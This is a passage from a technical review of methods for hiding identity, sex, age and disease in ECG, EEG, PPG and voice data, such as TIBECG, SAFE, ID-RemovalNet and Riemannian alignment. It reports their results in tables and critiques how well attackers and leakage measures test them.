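A developer can lower this bound without knowing how many bits of leakage remain, because H(X|S) is unknown for real recordings. An imperfect decoder also loosens the bound, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that autoencoders of this kind still leak when trained without an adversary. Zhong and colleagues object that the method optimises substitute bounds whose relation to the original objective is unclear.

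*Deep Privacy Funnel Model* compared two estimates of the leakage term on face-recognition embeddings, one from a classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute and one from the decoder-based bound. Its utility term rewarded preserving the whole embedding rather than the answer to one task. The table shows the results for one face-recognition network with sex as the sensitive attribute. The matching rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts while accepting 10% of different-person pairs.

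| Leakage weight α | Matching rate, classifier | Sex, classifier | Matching rate, bound | Sex, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.6% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 85.9% | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 68.0% | 79.5% |

With either method, matching became much worse before sex became hard to predict. Some conflict between matching people and hiding their sex is unavoidable, because a representation that identifies everyone perfectly also determines their sex. At α = 1, the decoder-based bound gave worse matching and slightly more leakage than the classifier. So a guaranteed upper bound is not necessarily the better training signal.

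### TIBECG

Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, applied a bottleneck to ECGs that a device sends to a remote diagnostic service. They assumed the service's classifier is proprietary and accepts only a waveform, so the device has to send a waveform rather than a representation.

The data were 6,386 ten-second hospital recordings with nine possible diagnoses, including normal rhythm. A hospital ECG has twelve leads, each recording the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. Six come from electrodes on the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six from electrodes on the chest (V1 to V6). Chen and Seita treated each lead as a separate recording.

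For each lead, they first trained a diagnostic classifier and froze it. They then trained a second network, the protector, to alter the waveform:

1. An encoder extracts 64 features at each of the 2,500 time points.
2. A pooling step averages these over time, leaving *L* positions.
3. The network adds random noise, as in Alemi and colleagues' encoder.
4. Interpolation and a small output layer turn the result back into 2,500 samples.
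5. The device restores the original average level and overall size of the waveform, which bypass the bottleneck.

The loss was the squared difference between the classifier's nine scores on the original waveform and its nine scores on the altered one. It used no age or sex labels and no KL penalty. Instead, the bottleneck was the number of time positions, *L*, which Chen and Seita varied over 21 values from 50 to 2,500. All 21 networks had the same number of trainable parameters.

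#### Measuring the gain

The researchers trained new attackers to predict age and sex from each kind of altered waveform. For comparison, they also trained attackers on the original waveform and on the nine diagnostic scores alone. The scores alone still revealed sex with a median AUC of 0.673 across leads, compared with 0.792 for the original waveform. For sex, the percentage gain is

gain = 100 × (AUC<sub>original</sub> − AUC<sub>altered</sub>) / (AUC<sub>original</sub> − AUC<sub>scores</sub>).

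A gain of 100% means that these attackers learn no more from the altered waveform than from the scores, though they may still do better than chance.

On lead V4 with *L* = 500, for example, an attacker could still predict sex almost as well as before. The AUC for sex fell from 0.847 to 0.835, which closed 7.55% of the gap to the scores alone, at 0.683 (0.01235 of 0.16369). The average error in predicted age rose from 10.8 to 11.4 years, which closed 21% of the gap to the scores alone, at 13.9 years.

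Chen and Seita measured utility by macro-F1, the average across the nine diagnoses of a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. For each lead, they considered only values of *L* that kept at least 95% of the original macro-F1. They judged each of these values by its result for the less well protected attribute and chose the best.

| Lead | Chosen *L* | Utility kept | Sex AUC | Sex gap closed | Age gap closed |
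|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aVR | 100 | 95.3% | 0.723 | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| V1 | 110 | 95.8% | 0.738 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| I | 150 | 95.9% | 0.749 | 36.0% | 32.8% |
| V2 | 500 | 96.7% | 0.816 | 22.6% | 35.1% |
| V4 | 500 | 96.8% | 0.835 | 7.6% | 21.1% |
| Median of all 12 | – | 95.7% | 0.744 | 35.0% | 32.5% |

The median AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.792 to 0.744, and the median error in predicting age rose from 11.1 to 12.0 years.

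#### Noise, rounding and downsampling

The study compared TIBECG with Gaussian noise, Laplace noise, rounding and shuffling of time blocks, each at two strengths. On every lead, TIBECG protected the less protected attribute better than any of these simpler alterations that also kept 95% of the utility. The median advantage was 22 percentage points.

That comparison favours TIBECG because it had 21 settings to choose from, while the comparator had eight. The medians across leads use fixed settings rather than a different setting chosen for each lead.

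| Alteration | Utility kept | Sex gap closed | Age gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIBECG, *L* = 2,500 | 98.0% | 8.7% | 10.3% |
| TIBECG, *L* = 250 | 96.8% | 21.1% | 20.7% |
| TIBECG, *L* = 50 | 73.9% | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| Rounding to 64 levels | 99.4% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Rounding to 8 levels | 76.3% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Laplace noise, weaker setting | 95.0% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Shuffling two-second blocks | 87.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

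Even with *L* = 250 on every lead, TIBECG keeps more utility than the weaker Laplace noise and closes about three times as much of each gap. But it closes about 21% of each gap, compared with 35% and 32% when the length is chosen separately for each lead.

Downsampling, which uses fewer measurements per second, gave a different result. Chen and Seita matched each sampling rate to a TIBECG network with the same number of time positions in ten seconds and trained a new diagnostic classifier for each rate.

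| Sampling rate | TIBECG's utility advantage, points | Difference in sex gap closed, points | Difference in age gap closed, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per second | +43.9 | −66.7 | −46.3 |
| 10 per second | +45.7 | −39.2 | −31.0 |
| 25 per second | +14.5 | −18.3 | −19.0 |
| 50 per second | +5.3 | −11.0 | −6.7 |

Downsampling hid age and sex better but damaged the diagnosis more, so these figures do not show which method has the better trade-off. The researchers also reused a smoothing filter designed for a higher sampling rate, which may have put downsampling at a disadvantage.

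#### KL divergence as a privacy measure

Chen and Seita calculated the KL divergence after training to see whether it tracks leakage. Within a lead, shorter bottlenecks usually had both a lower divergence and less leakage, but a lead with a lower divergence than another could leak more. V2 and V4 had the same AUC for sex on the original waveform (0.847) and the same chosen bottleneck length. With the bottleneck, V4 had the lower divergence (123,000 nats compared with 132,000) but the higher AUC for sex (0.835 compared with 0.816).

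The size of these numbers helps explain why. A divergence of 123,000 natural units is about 178,000 bits, while a person's sex is at most 1 bit. Even at *L* = 50, the median was about 20,000 bits. A limit this high cannot show whether that one bit remains. The divergence also includes the mismatch with the bell curve, which is not information about the signal.

As the bottleneck's length *L* fell from 2,500 numbers to 50, the average divergence per number rose from 3.2 to 4.3 natural units, so the remaining numbers departed further from the bell curve on average. The total divergence therefore fell by a smaller proportion than the length did.

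The bound also doesn't cover everything the device sends, because the waveform's average level and size bypass the bottleneck. An attacker who used only these two features of the released V4 waveform predicted sex with an AUC of 0.682. The test cannot show how much of this performance came from the bypass, because the bottleneck's output also affects both features.

#### Limits of the study

The researchers chose each lead's length using the same test results that they reported, which makes the chosen settings look better than they would on new data. To check whether the choices were stable, they repeated the selection ten times, leaving out a different one of the ten test groups each time. The length chosen for lead V6 stayed the same all ten times, but the lengths for V2 and aVL each stayed the same only twice.

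The training and test data shared no recordings, but they may have shared patients, because the dataset lacked the identifiers needed to check. Some of the attackers' accuracy may therefore come from recognising patients. The study did not test whether attackers could identify patients, and no cardiologist checked whether the altered waveforms were still readable. Chen and Seita recommend sending only the scores whenever the classifier can run on the device.

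### Low-precision numbers for voice

Storing numbers in fewer bits also limits the information they can carry. *Mixed-Precision Information Bottlenecks for On-Device Trait-State Disentanglement in Bipolar Agitation Detection* (Chandra, 2026) used this to detect agitation from voice while hiding the speaker's identity. One encoder feeds two output layers. The trait layer represents the speaker with 64 numbers of 16 bits each. The state layer produces 32 numbers of 4 bits each, so each can take only 16 values. The system predicts agitation from the state layer's numbers alone.

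A list of *d* numbers with *b* bits each has at most 2<sup>db</sup> possible values, so

I(X;U) ≤ *d* · *b*.

The limit for the state layer is 32 × 4 = 128 bits and requires no random noise or KL penalty. Training also penalises correlation between the two layers and rewards trait numbers that stay similar across a person's sessions.

The data came from 833 people with agitation ratings from 0 to 4, each recorded in about four sessions. For speakers outside the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual agitation was 0.117 (95% confidence interval 0.089 to 0.145), where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. The best alternative that Chandra tested reached 0.095. The system caught 72% of cases of moderate or worse agitation, but only 34% of its alarms were correct.

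Chandra measured speaker leakage on about 120 participants with bipolar disorder, using the equal error rate. This is the error rate of a speaker verification test at the threshold where it wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it rejects the same speaker. An equal error rate of 0.50 is chance.

| Representation | Correct speaker out of 120 | Equal error rate | Estimated bits about the speaker |
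|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.9% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Same encoder design, adversarial training | 31% | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Mutual information minimisation | 19% | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 4-bit state layer | 8.3% | 0.42 | 0.89 |

The state layer leaked the least of the trained representations. Its 128-bit limit cannot explain this, because identifying one of 120 people takes only 6.9 bits. The coarseness of each number evidently mattered more than the total number of bits. Chandra also tried other ways of dividing up 128 bits, and with eight 16-bit numbers, the speaker was identified 31% of the time, with an equal error rate of 0.28.

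The equal error rate of 0.42, which is close to chance, comes from comparing embeddings with a fixed formula, cosine similarity. An attacker who trains a comparison method may do better. The 8.3% identification accuracy is ten times chance, and Chandra attributes it mostly to sex and age rather than individual identity. But sex and the three age groups used in the analysis divide the speakers into only six groups, so knowing both perfectly would allow an accuracy of at most 5%. The rest must come from finer information about age or from information about individuals.

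The estimate of 0.89 bits is also uncertain. Chandra used a method that infers mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The same method gave 0.12 bits for random numbers, which carry no information about the speaker. The reported confidence interval, 0.82 to 0.96, accounts for variation between samples but not for this kind of bias. The identification accuracy alone implies at least 0.17 bits, by a standard inequality, but the experiment establishes no upper limit below the full 6.9 bits.

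Adding noise reduced the AUC for membership inference from 0.88 to 0.52, which is close to chance, but it also reduced the correlation from 0.117 to 0.088. The paper's summary reports the AUC with noise alongside the correlation without noise.

The leakage figures also describe single recordings, while the system produces a new set of state numbers every five seconds. If each set carries 0.89 bits about the speaker, an attacker needs at least eight sets to identify one person among 120, and probably more because successive recordings repeat some information. Chandra's design keeps the numbers on the device, so this risk arises only if someone shares or extracts them.

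## Can identity be separated out and discarded?

Like Chandra's separate trait and state layers, several methods for EEG and PPG try to find whatever identifies the person and discard it. Some look for identity in a network's internal features, others in a person's average or in the geometry of their recordings.

### Subtracting identity features

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RemovalNet*, assume that the features a network extracts from EEG are a sum,

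F = F<sub>task</sub> + F<sub>id</sub>,

so that subtracting the identity features leaves only the task features. Their network does the following:

1. It rescales the recordings with Euclidean alignment, a standard method explained below.
2. Shared layers extract features from the waveform and its frequency content, and the network derives task features and identity features from them.
3. During training, a gradient reversal layer and a penalty on correlation push the task and identity features apart.
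4. The network subtracts the identity features from the full set.
5. A selection step learns which of the remaining features matter most for the task.
6. A "re-fusion" step adds back features from the identity branch. Their weight is 1/(1 + e<sup>ℓ/τ</sup>), where ℓ is the loss of a classifier that predicts the task from them and τ is a constant, so features that help the task get more weight.

The correlation penalty is weak because it first reduces each set of features to a single number, and one number can determine the other even when their correlation is zero. For example, if the task number is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the identity number is its square, their correlation is zero. The published training objective also subtracts the correlation from a loss that the network minimises, which would reward correlation. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because the text describes penalising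 correlation.

The researchers used four public datasets, each with 8 to 16 people. In one of them, BCI Competition IV 2a, nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. On each dataset, the researchers tried four designs for the shared layers and tested on a session left out of training. The table shows the average result across the 16 combinations of dataset and design after each step was added.

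| Steps included | Task accuracy | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 74.1% |
| + alignment | 63.8% | 77.4% |
| + decorrelation | 63.6% | 11.6% |
| + subtraction | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| + feature selection | 66.3% | 0.2% |
| + re-fusion | 67.1% | 0.4% |

Wang, Ruan and colleagues report that their method removes identity and improves decoding by 3.28 percentage points over aligned EEG. The improvement came from feature selection and re-fusion, which raised task accuracy by about 3.5 points after the removal steps, decorrelation and subtraction, had lowered it by about 0.3. Feature selection might have helped just as much with the identity features still present, but the study did not test that combination. The results support a weaker claim, that these removal steps reduce task accuracy very little.

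The identity score of 0.4% is far below chance, which averages about 10% across the four datasets. A classifier that is reliably wrong still reveals information about identity. With nine people, ruling out the person it names gives about log<sub>2</sub>(9/8), or 0.17 bits, and a new classifier might find much more. A plausible explanation for the low score is that subtraction changed the features after the identity classifier had learned to use them. The paper describes no attacker trained from scratch on the final features, so the score does not show how much identity information they still carry.

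### Masking features and rebuilding the signal

*Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2026) describes SAFE, a system that suppresses features instead of subtracting them. An encoder turns each EEG trial into a list of features. A second network uses the same trial to produce a mask, which multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. A decoder then turns the masked features back into an EEG signal, so other researchers can analyse it with their usual software.

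The mask is partly random. For each feature, the mask network outputs log α and β, and the program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

*s* = σ((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + log α) / β).

It then stretches *s* and clips it to the range 0 to 1, so most features end up almost fully on or off. Mehlman and Narayanan chose a random mask to make the system harder to reverse.

Two classifiers, one for the task and one for identity, train on the rebuilt EEG. The encoder, mask network and decoder minimise

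θ<sub>task</sub>L<sub>task</sub> + θ<sub>mse</sub>L<sub>mse</sub> + θ<sub>kl</sub>L<sub>kl</sub> − θ<sub>id</sub>L<sub>id</sub>.

L<sub>mse</sub> is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt signals. L<sub>kl</sub> measures how much the task classifier's output changes between them. The last term comes from the usual adversary, which the program often updated several times per batch so that it kept up with the encoder.

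The theory behind the mask adds up the information in each feature to get the information in all of them. It assumes that the features are independent given the label, but even then the sum is only an upper limit, because two features can carry the same information. If the assumption fails, two features that carry no identity information separately can identify a person together, and a rule that evaluates features one at a time would keep both.

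#### Three attackers

Mehlman and Narayanan tested three attack scenarios. In the "unmasking" scenario, the attacker trains an identity classifier on clean EEG and applies it to protected EEG. In the "inference" scenario, the attacker trains the classifier on protected EEG and applies it to clean EEG. In the "open eval" scenario, anyone can run recordings through SAFE, so the attacker trains and tests on protected EEG.

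| Dataset (people) | Task, clean | Task, protected | Identity, chance | Identity, clean | Unmasking | Open eval | Open eval, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand movements (105) | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.956 | 0.017 | 0.122 | 0.218 |
| BCI IV 2a (9) | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.111 | 0.991 | 0.186 | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| GigaDB, imagined hand movements (52) | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.019 | 0.997 | 0.033 | 0.645 | 0.776 |
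| SMNI, type of picture shown (121) | 0.677 | 0.571 | 0.008 | 0.878 | 0.011 | 0.119 | 0.201 |
| SMNI, alcoholism (121) | 0.677 | 0.646 | 0.008 | 0.876 | 0.011 | 0.146 | 0.247 |

Inference attackers did about as badly as unmasking attackers, scoring between 0.017 and 0.161. Mehlman and Narayanan call the protection in the open situation "fairly robust", but on GigaDB an attacker could pick the right person out of 52 from a single trial 64.5% of the time, which is 34 times the rate expected by chance.

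When an attacker trained on clean data fails, that is weak evidence that identity information was removed. SAFE without its mask resisted those attackers just as well, even though it left more identity information in the signal (last two columns). A task classifier trained on clean GigaDB recordings also did worse on protected ones (0.591, compared with 0.642 after training on protected data), even though SAFE tries to preserve the task. Part of the unmasking attacker's failure therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of applying a classifier to data unlike its training data. Keeping SAFE secret would preserve that difficulty for both attackers and legitimate users.

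On BCI IV 2a, the identity test used held-out trials from the same session as the training trials, so the attacker may have identified people partly by their recording session. Mehlman and Narayanan likewise suggest that differences in recording conditions made the participants in this dataset easier to identify.

Alcoholism is a fixed trait here, so data that can be used to detect it must also reveal something about identity. But detecting it with 65% accuracy requires only about 0.06 bits of information, far too little to explain an identification rate of 14.6% among 121 people, so most of the identity leak was avoidable in principle.

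### Subtracting a recording's average

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching PPG How, Not Who*, look for identity in an average. They wanted wearables with only a pulse sensor (PPG) to track changes in a person's heart and circulation. A frozen ECG encoder, the teacher, computes an embedding of each ten-second window of ECG, and a student network learns to predict that embedding from the PPG recorded at the same time. They trained the student on 282 recordings of patients during surgery.

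They split the teacher's embedding *z* of window *i* in recording *r* into two parts:

*z*<sub>ri</sub> = μ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>ri</sub>.

The average over the recording, μ<sub>r</sub>, is called the trait, and the deviation from it, δ<sub>ri</sub>, is called the state. The averages account for 59% of the variation in the teacher's embeddings, or 40% after rescaling each coordinate to equal variance. A student trained to match the whole embedding is therefore trained in large part to distinguish recordings. Across 34 training runs, the students that best memorised the averages of the training patients tended to learn least about changes within new patients (rank correlation −0.79).

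The new training objective compares deviations:

L = λ · Huber(*ẑ*, *z*) + 1 − cos(*d*, *e*).

Here *ẑ* is the student's prediction. The program takes 16 windows from each recording in a batch. It subtracts the student's average over those windows from each of the student's predictions to get *d*, and does the same with the teacher's embeddings to get *e*. The cosine term rewards *d* and *e* for pointing in the same direction. The Huber term, called the anchor, measures the error between the full embeddings and penalises large errors less steeply than a squared error does.

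| Results on new patients, one PPG encoder | Usual training | With the deviation term |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher's deviations | 0.136 | 0.307 |
| Error in heart rate, beats per minute | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Error in systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 8.93 | 8.77 |
| Error in age, years | 10.23 | 10.22 |
| AUC for sex | 0.558 | 0.549 |
| Right person among 75 (chance 1.3%) | 8.9% | 11.6% |

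The student followed changes better, and agreement also rose on recordings from a second hospital, from 0.049 to 0.129. Predictions of age and sex stayed about the same, and identification became slightly easier. The method was not designed for privacy, and the anchor is meant to keep the trait.

Dropping the anchor would not make the output private either. Suppose one coordinate of the teacher's embedding is 5, 6 and 7 in three windows, so its deviations from the average are −1, 0 and +1. A student that outputs 105, 106 and 107 has the same deviations and is not penalized, although the offset of 100 could identify the patient. Without the anchor, the agreement between the student's averages and the teacher's fell from 0.219 to 0.013, but the student's averages could still differ from one patient to the next.

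To hide a person's average, the device would have to subtract it from the embedding it releases. Like the linear erasure of *LEACE* (2023), this would defeat linear classifiers but leave differences in spread. It could also leave differences within each task. If a feature is +2 for left and −2 for right in one person, and +1 and −1 in another, both people average zero, but anyone who knows that the movement was "left" can tell them apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of leak in chest X-ray embeddings. Even after the embeddings were adjusted so that patients with and without a chest tube had the same average, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

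### Covariance matrices

Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, equalise both the average and the spread. They apply the idea to covariance matrices, which many motor-imagery decoders use instead of the waveform. For a trial *X* with *t* samples in each channel, the covariance matrix is

C = XX<sup>T</sup> / *t*.

The diagonal entries of an EEG covariance matrix give the power in each channel, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of channels rises and falls together. Imagining a hand movement typically weakens the rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second over the opposite side of the brain, so the matrix changes with which hand the person imagines moving. It also differs from person to person.

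Ordinary averages and distances suit these matrices poorly. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) explains that they occupy a curved space, in which Riemannian methods measure distance along the shortest path that stays inside the space. The usual distance between matrices P and Q is

‖log(P<sup>−1/2</sup>QP<sup>−1/2</sup>)‖,

where log is the matrix logarithm. If the channels are uncorrelated, only the ratios of their powers matter, and the mean is the geometric mean of the powers. Taking logarithms relative to a common mean turns each matrix into an ordinary vector in what is called the tangent space, where standard classifiers work.

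### Aligning the mean and the spread

In this example, two people, A and B, each have two uncorrelated channels, one over the left side of the brain and one over the right. Each entry below gives the power in the left and right channels.

| Recording | Original | After mean alignment | After scatter whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A imagines left | 64, 1 | 16, 1 | 12.0, 1.3 |
| A imagines right | 4, 16 | 1, 16 | 1.3, 12.0 |
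| B imagines left | 2, 2 | 8, 2 | 12.0, 1.3 |
| B imagines right | 0.5, 8 | 2, 8 | 1.3, 12.0 |

A's geometric mean is (16, 4), B's is (1, 4), and the mean over both is (4, 4). Mean alignment moves each person's mean to the common one with the matrix

W<sub>u</sub> = L<sub>C̄</sub> L<sub>C̄u</sub><sup>−1</sup>,

where C̄<sub>u</sub> is the person's mean, C̄ is the common mean, and L is a matrix square root (the Cholesky factor). In this example, it halves A's left-channel signal and doubles B's, which divides A's power by four and multiplies B's by four.

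The two people now have the same mean, but A's powers still swing further. Measured in doublings from the common mean, A's trials lie at ±2 and B's at ±1. Scatter whitening gives both people the same spread by multiplying their tangent-space vectors by

A<sub>u</sub> = S<sup>1/2</sup> S<sub>u</sub><sup>−1/2</sup>,

where S<sub>u</sub> is the covariance of the person's own vectors and S is that of everyone's. The pooled variance is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the common spread is √2.5, or 1.58 doublings. The program multiplies A's vectors by 0.79 and B's by 1.58. The trials then reveal the imagined side and nothing about the person.

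Finally, the method changes the EEG itself so that it has the new covariance C*:

X′ = L<sub>C*</sub> L<sub>C</sub><sup>−1</sup> X.

A strength between 0 and 1 controls each step. Muhaimin and Nagarajan used 0.9 for mean alignment. For scatter whitening, they used 0.35 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. With the means fully aligned, a whitening strength of 0.35 would leave A and B with spreads of 1.85 and 1.20 doublings, so the settings they used only partly equalise people. Two optional steps realign the middle of the frequency band and correct the small shift this causes.

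### Results on two motor-imagery datasets

The tests used BCI IV 2a and OpenBMI, which has 54 people imagining left or right movements. Both datasets have two sessions per person. The researchers fitted the transform on the first session and applied it unchanged to the second. They then trained five covariance-based attackers on the transformed first session and tested how well each could identify the person in each trial of the transformed second session. The table gives the best attacker's score for each version of the method.

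| Method | BCI IV 2a: attacker | BCI IV 2a: decoding | OpenBMI: attacker | OpenBMI: decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering to 8–30 cycles per second only | 90.8% | 71.9% | 90.8% | 65.1% |
| Full transform | 15.6% | 64.9% | 9.9% | 63.0% |
| Without mean alignment | 53.5% | 51.2% | 61.4% | 56.6% |
| Without scatter whitening | 38.1% | 70.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Mean alignment alone | 29.5% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
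| Scatter whitening alone | 84.1% | 53.3% | 84.7% | 58.8% |
| Euclidean alignment | 69.0% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 65.8% |
| Recentring and scaling | 46.3% | 69.8% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Chance | 11.1% | 25% | 1.9% | 50% |

The full transform lowered decoding accuracy by 7.0 points on BCI IV 2a and 2.1 on OpenBMI. Accuracy varies by a few tenths of a point between runs. OpenBMI decoding starts closer to chance, so both drops are about 15% of the decoder's advantage over guessing. Other decoders lost up to 9.0 points on BCI IV 2a and 6.9 on OpenBMI.

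Neither of the two main steps, mean alignment and whitening, is enough alone. Mean alignment involves no trade-off between privacy and decoding over most of its range. Raising its strength from 0 to 0.9 on BCI IV 2a, with the other settings fixed, improved both. Whitening without mean alignment damages decoding, probably because the whitening matrix then multiplies each person's offset from the common mean as well as their spread. Stronger whitening improves privacy but worsens decoding. As its strength rose from 0.20 to 0.70 on the same dataset, the best attacker's score fell from 20.2% to 12.8% and the decoding score fell from 68.9% to 55.2%.

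Part of the decoding loss occurred because the transform reduced a difference between the two sides of the head. The contrast between right-hand and left-hand imagery differed between the sides by 5.04 percentage points before the transform and by 1.16 afterwards.

#### Comparison with Euclidean alignment

He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, designed Euclidean alignment to help decoders work on new people. It multiplies each trial by R<sup>−1/2</sup>, where R is the ordinary average of that person's covariance matrices, and needs no task labels. After alignment in the two-person example, A's "left" trials have powers of 1.88 and 0.12 and B's have powers of 1.60 and 0.40, so the difference in spread remains.

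EEG trials can still identify people after Euclidean alignment. In the comparison by Muhaimin and Nagarajan, the best attacker identified the right person for 69.0% of aligned trials on BCI IV 2a and 48.4% on OpenBMI. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) argues that the method raises no privacy issue because it uses only a person's own data. That is true of the calculation, but the argument doesn't account for what the aligned trials reveal.

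Muhaimin and Nagarajan's "recentring and scaling" row is a version of Riemannian Procrustes analysis without the rotation. *Geometry-Aware Deep Congruence Networks for Manifold Learning in Cross-Subject Motor Imagery* (2025) explains that the full method recentres, scales and rotates each person's matrices. Scaling multiplies a person's whole spread by one number, whereas whitening also adjusts its shape. The difference was large on OpenBMI, where whitening left a fifth of the attacker's accuracy with about the same decoding performance.

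#### Pooling trials from a session

An attacker who holds a whole session can combine its trials to identify the person. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested this by comparing the average tangent-space vector of a group of trials with each person's average from the first session. Before protection, this method identified the correct person on BCI IV 2a 88.3% of the time with one trial and 100% with fifty. On OpenBMI, accuracy rose from 82.5% with one trial to 90.7% with all the trials. After protection, neither this method nor three other ways of combining trials beat chance by more than two percentage points.

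This is encouraging, but the study does not appear to have pooled the results of its best attacker. With a single OpenBMI trial, the methods it did pool were right at most 2.6% of the time, while the best attacker in the main test reached 9.9%. That attacker is right five times as often as chance on each trial, so pooling 200 trials could make it much more accurate.

In measurements on the second session, people overlapped more because the spread of each person's trials grew, from 8.0 to 14.7 on BCI IV 2a and from 10.1 to 26.6 on OpenBMI. The distance between people's means barely changed (13.0 to 12.4 and 16.2 to 17.1), so people had not simply moved to a common centre. A person's two sessions also ended up no closer together than sessions from different people.

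The attacker trained on the first session, where the transform had brought people's means together. If the means remain apart in later sessions, an attacker might be able to link two of those sessions. Muhaimin and Nagarajan leave that test to future work. The transform also protects only covariance, and a network that used the waveform still identified the person in 83.3% of trials on BCI IV 2a.

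#### The transform needs to know the wearer

Each person has their own W<sub>u</sub> and A<sub>u</sub>, so the device or data owner must know whose recording it is and already have a calibration session from that person. This suits a laboratory that is about to publish a labelled dataset, or a headset with one owner. Users of a shared headset would need to log in. One map for everyone would not work because recentring all the data on a single reference leaves the differences between people's means intact, as *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) points out.

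Once trained, SAFE does not need the person's identity, but an attacker who can run recordings through it gains an advantage. The Riemannian transform is untested against an attacker who has its maps.

### What "disentangled" can mean

Researchers often call a representation disentangled when they have split it into an identity part and a task part. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no method can guarantee such a split from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this is because different hidden causes can produce identical data.

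Suppose identity and mood were two independent numbers, each following a standard bell curve. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that each mix identity and mood, but the new pair has the same distribution as the original. Nobody can therefore tell from unlabelled recordings which pair separates identity from mood.

Training with labels can make one part of a representation good at predicting identity, but that part need not contain all the identity information. In *Subject Representation Learning from EEG using Graph Convolutional Variational Autoencoders*, Mishra, Samin and colleagues (2025) split an EEG autoencoder's representation into a subject part and a residual part. Contrastive training pulled recordings of the same person together in the subject part and recordings of the same task together in the residual part. The researchers tested each part for both identity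 and task information, and compared their model, GC-VASE, with an earlier one, CSLP-AE.

| Model and data | Person, from subject part | Person, from residual part | Task, from residual part | Task, from subject part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-VASE, laboratory tasks | 89.8% | 85.4% | 36.2% | 31.8% |
| CSLP-AE, laboratory tasks | 80.3% | 79.6% | 48.5% | 45.4% |
| GC-VASE, sleep | 70.9% | 70.6% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
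| CSLP-AE, sleep | 67.6% | 67.2% | 34.9% | 34.5% |

Discarding the subject part of Mishra and colleagues' representation would have done almost nothing to hide people's identities, because a classifier still recognised them from the residual part 85.4% of the time. Mishra and colleagues, who wanted to identify people rather than protect them, describe the two parts as disentangled partly because different people appear mixed together in a two-dimensional plot of the residual part.

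The labels also determine what each part means. The headset data has one session per person, so a "person" label is also a session label. In the PPG study, the trait is whatever stays constant through a recording, so a patient's low blood pressure would count as a trait if it lasted for the whole operation.

Disentanglement can be tested only for particular labels and a particular population. To test it for identity, a researcher can discard the identity part and train a new attacker to identify people from what remains. Even if the attacker fails, the remaining part may still reveal age or mood, since training may have left that information in either part.

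## Can mood, drowsiness and disease be hidden as well?

Most removal experiments hide identity, sex or age, which laboratories usually record for every participant. Few try to hide a disease or a passing state such as stress or drowsiness. Among diseases, researchers have most often tried to hide alcoholism, because one public EEG dataset includes labels for it.

The State University of New York recorded this collection in the mid-1990s. It covers 122 people, 77 with alcohol dependence and 45 controls, who looked at pictures while 64 electrodes recorded one second of EEG at a time. Matovu and Serwadda report in *Your Substance Abuse Disorder is an Open Secret!* that the patients had drunk heavily for at least 15 years and had gone through at least 30 days of full detoxification. A classifier trained on these labels therefore detects a lasting trait rather than drunkenness.

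### Making patients' EEG resemble that of controls

Yao and colleagues (2019) built a filter that hides alcoholism in EEG while preserving information about what a person is looking at. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish that data from real examples. Here the generator learns to turn EEG from a person with alcoholism into EEG that passes for a control subject's.

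Hanisch and colleagues report in their survey that a classifier recognised 90.6% of the EEG sequences from people with alcoholism before filtering and 0.6% after. Filtering also reduced accuracy on the picture task by 4.2%, but that accuracy was already low. In *Disguising Personal Identity Information in EEG Signals* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2020), a classifier of the same design identified the correct one of five picture conditions only 51.7% of the time.

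The attack appears to have used a classifier trained on unfiltered EEG, which makes it a weak test. The 0.6% covers only people with alcoholism, so a classifier that labelled everyone a control would score 0%, although its balanced accuracy would be 50%. A stronger test would train a new classifier to separate patients' filtered recordings from controls' recordings. If a device filtered only patients' recordings, any trace left by the filter would reveal the diagnosis. If it filtered everyone's, the test would have to use filtered recordings from controls too.

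### Choosing features that reveal less

Matovu and Serwadda assumed a stronger attacker in a system that verifies users' identities from EEG. The attacker is an insider, such as a database administrator, who has the stored EEG features and wants to know which users have alcoholism. They compared two sets of features from the alpha and beta bands. One contained the mean, spread and entropy of the power at six electrodes, and the other contained the power at each frequency from a single forehead electrode.

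The data came from 25 people with alcoholism and 25 controls. The attacker was trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, using the same kind of features in both. The table shows half total error rates, which are the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

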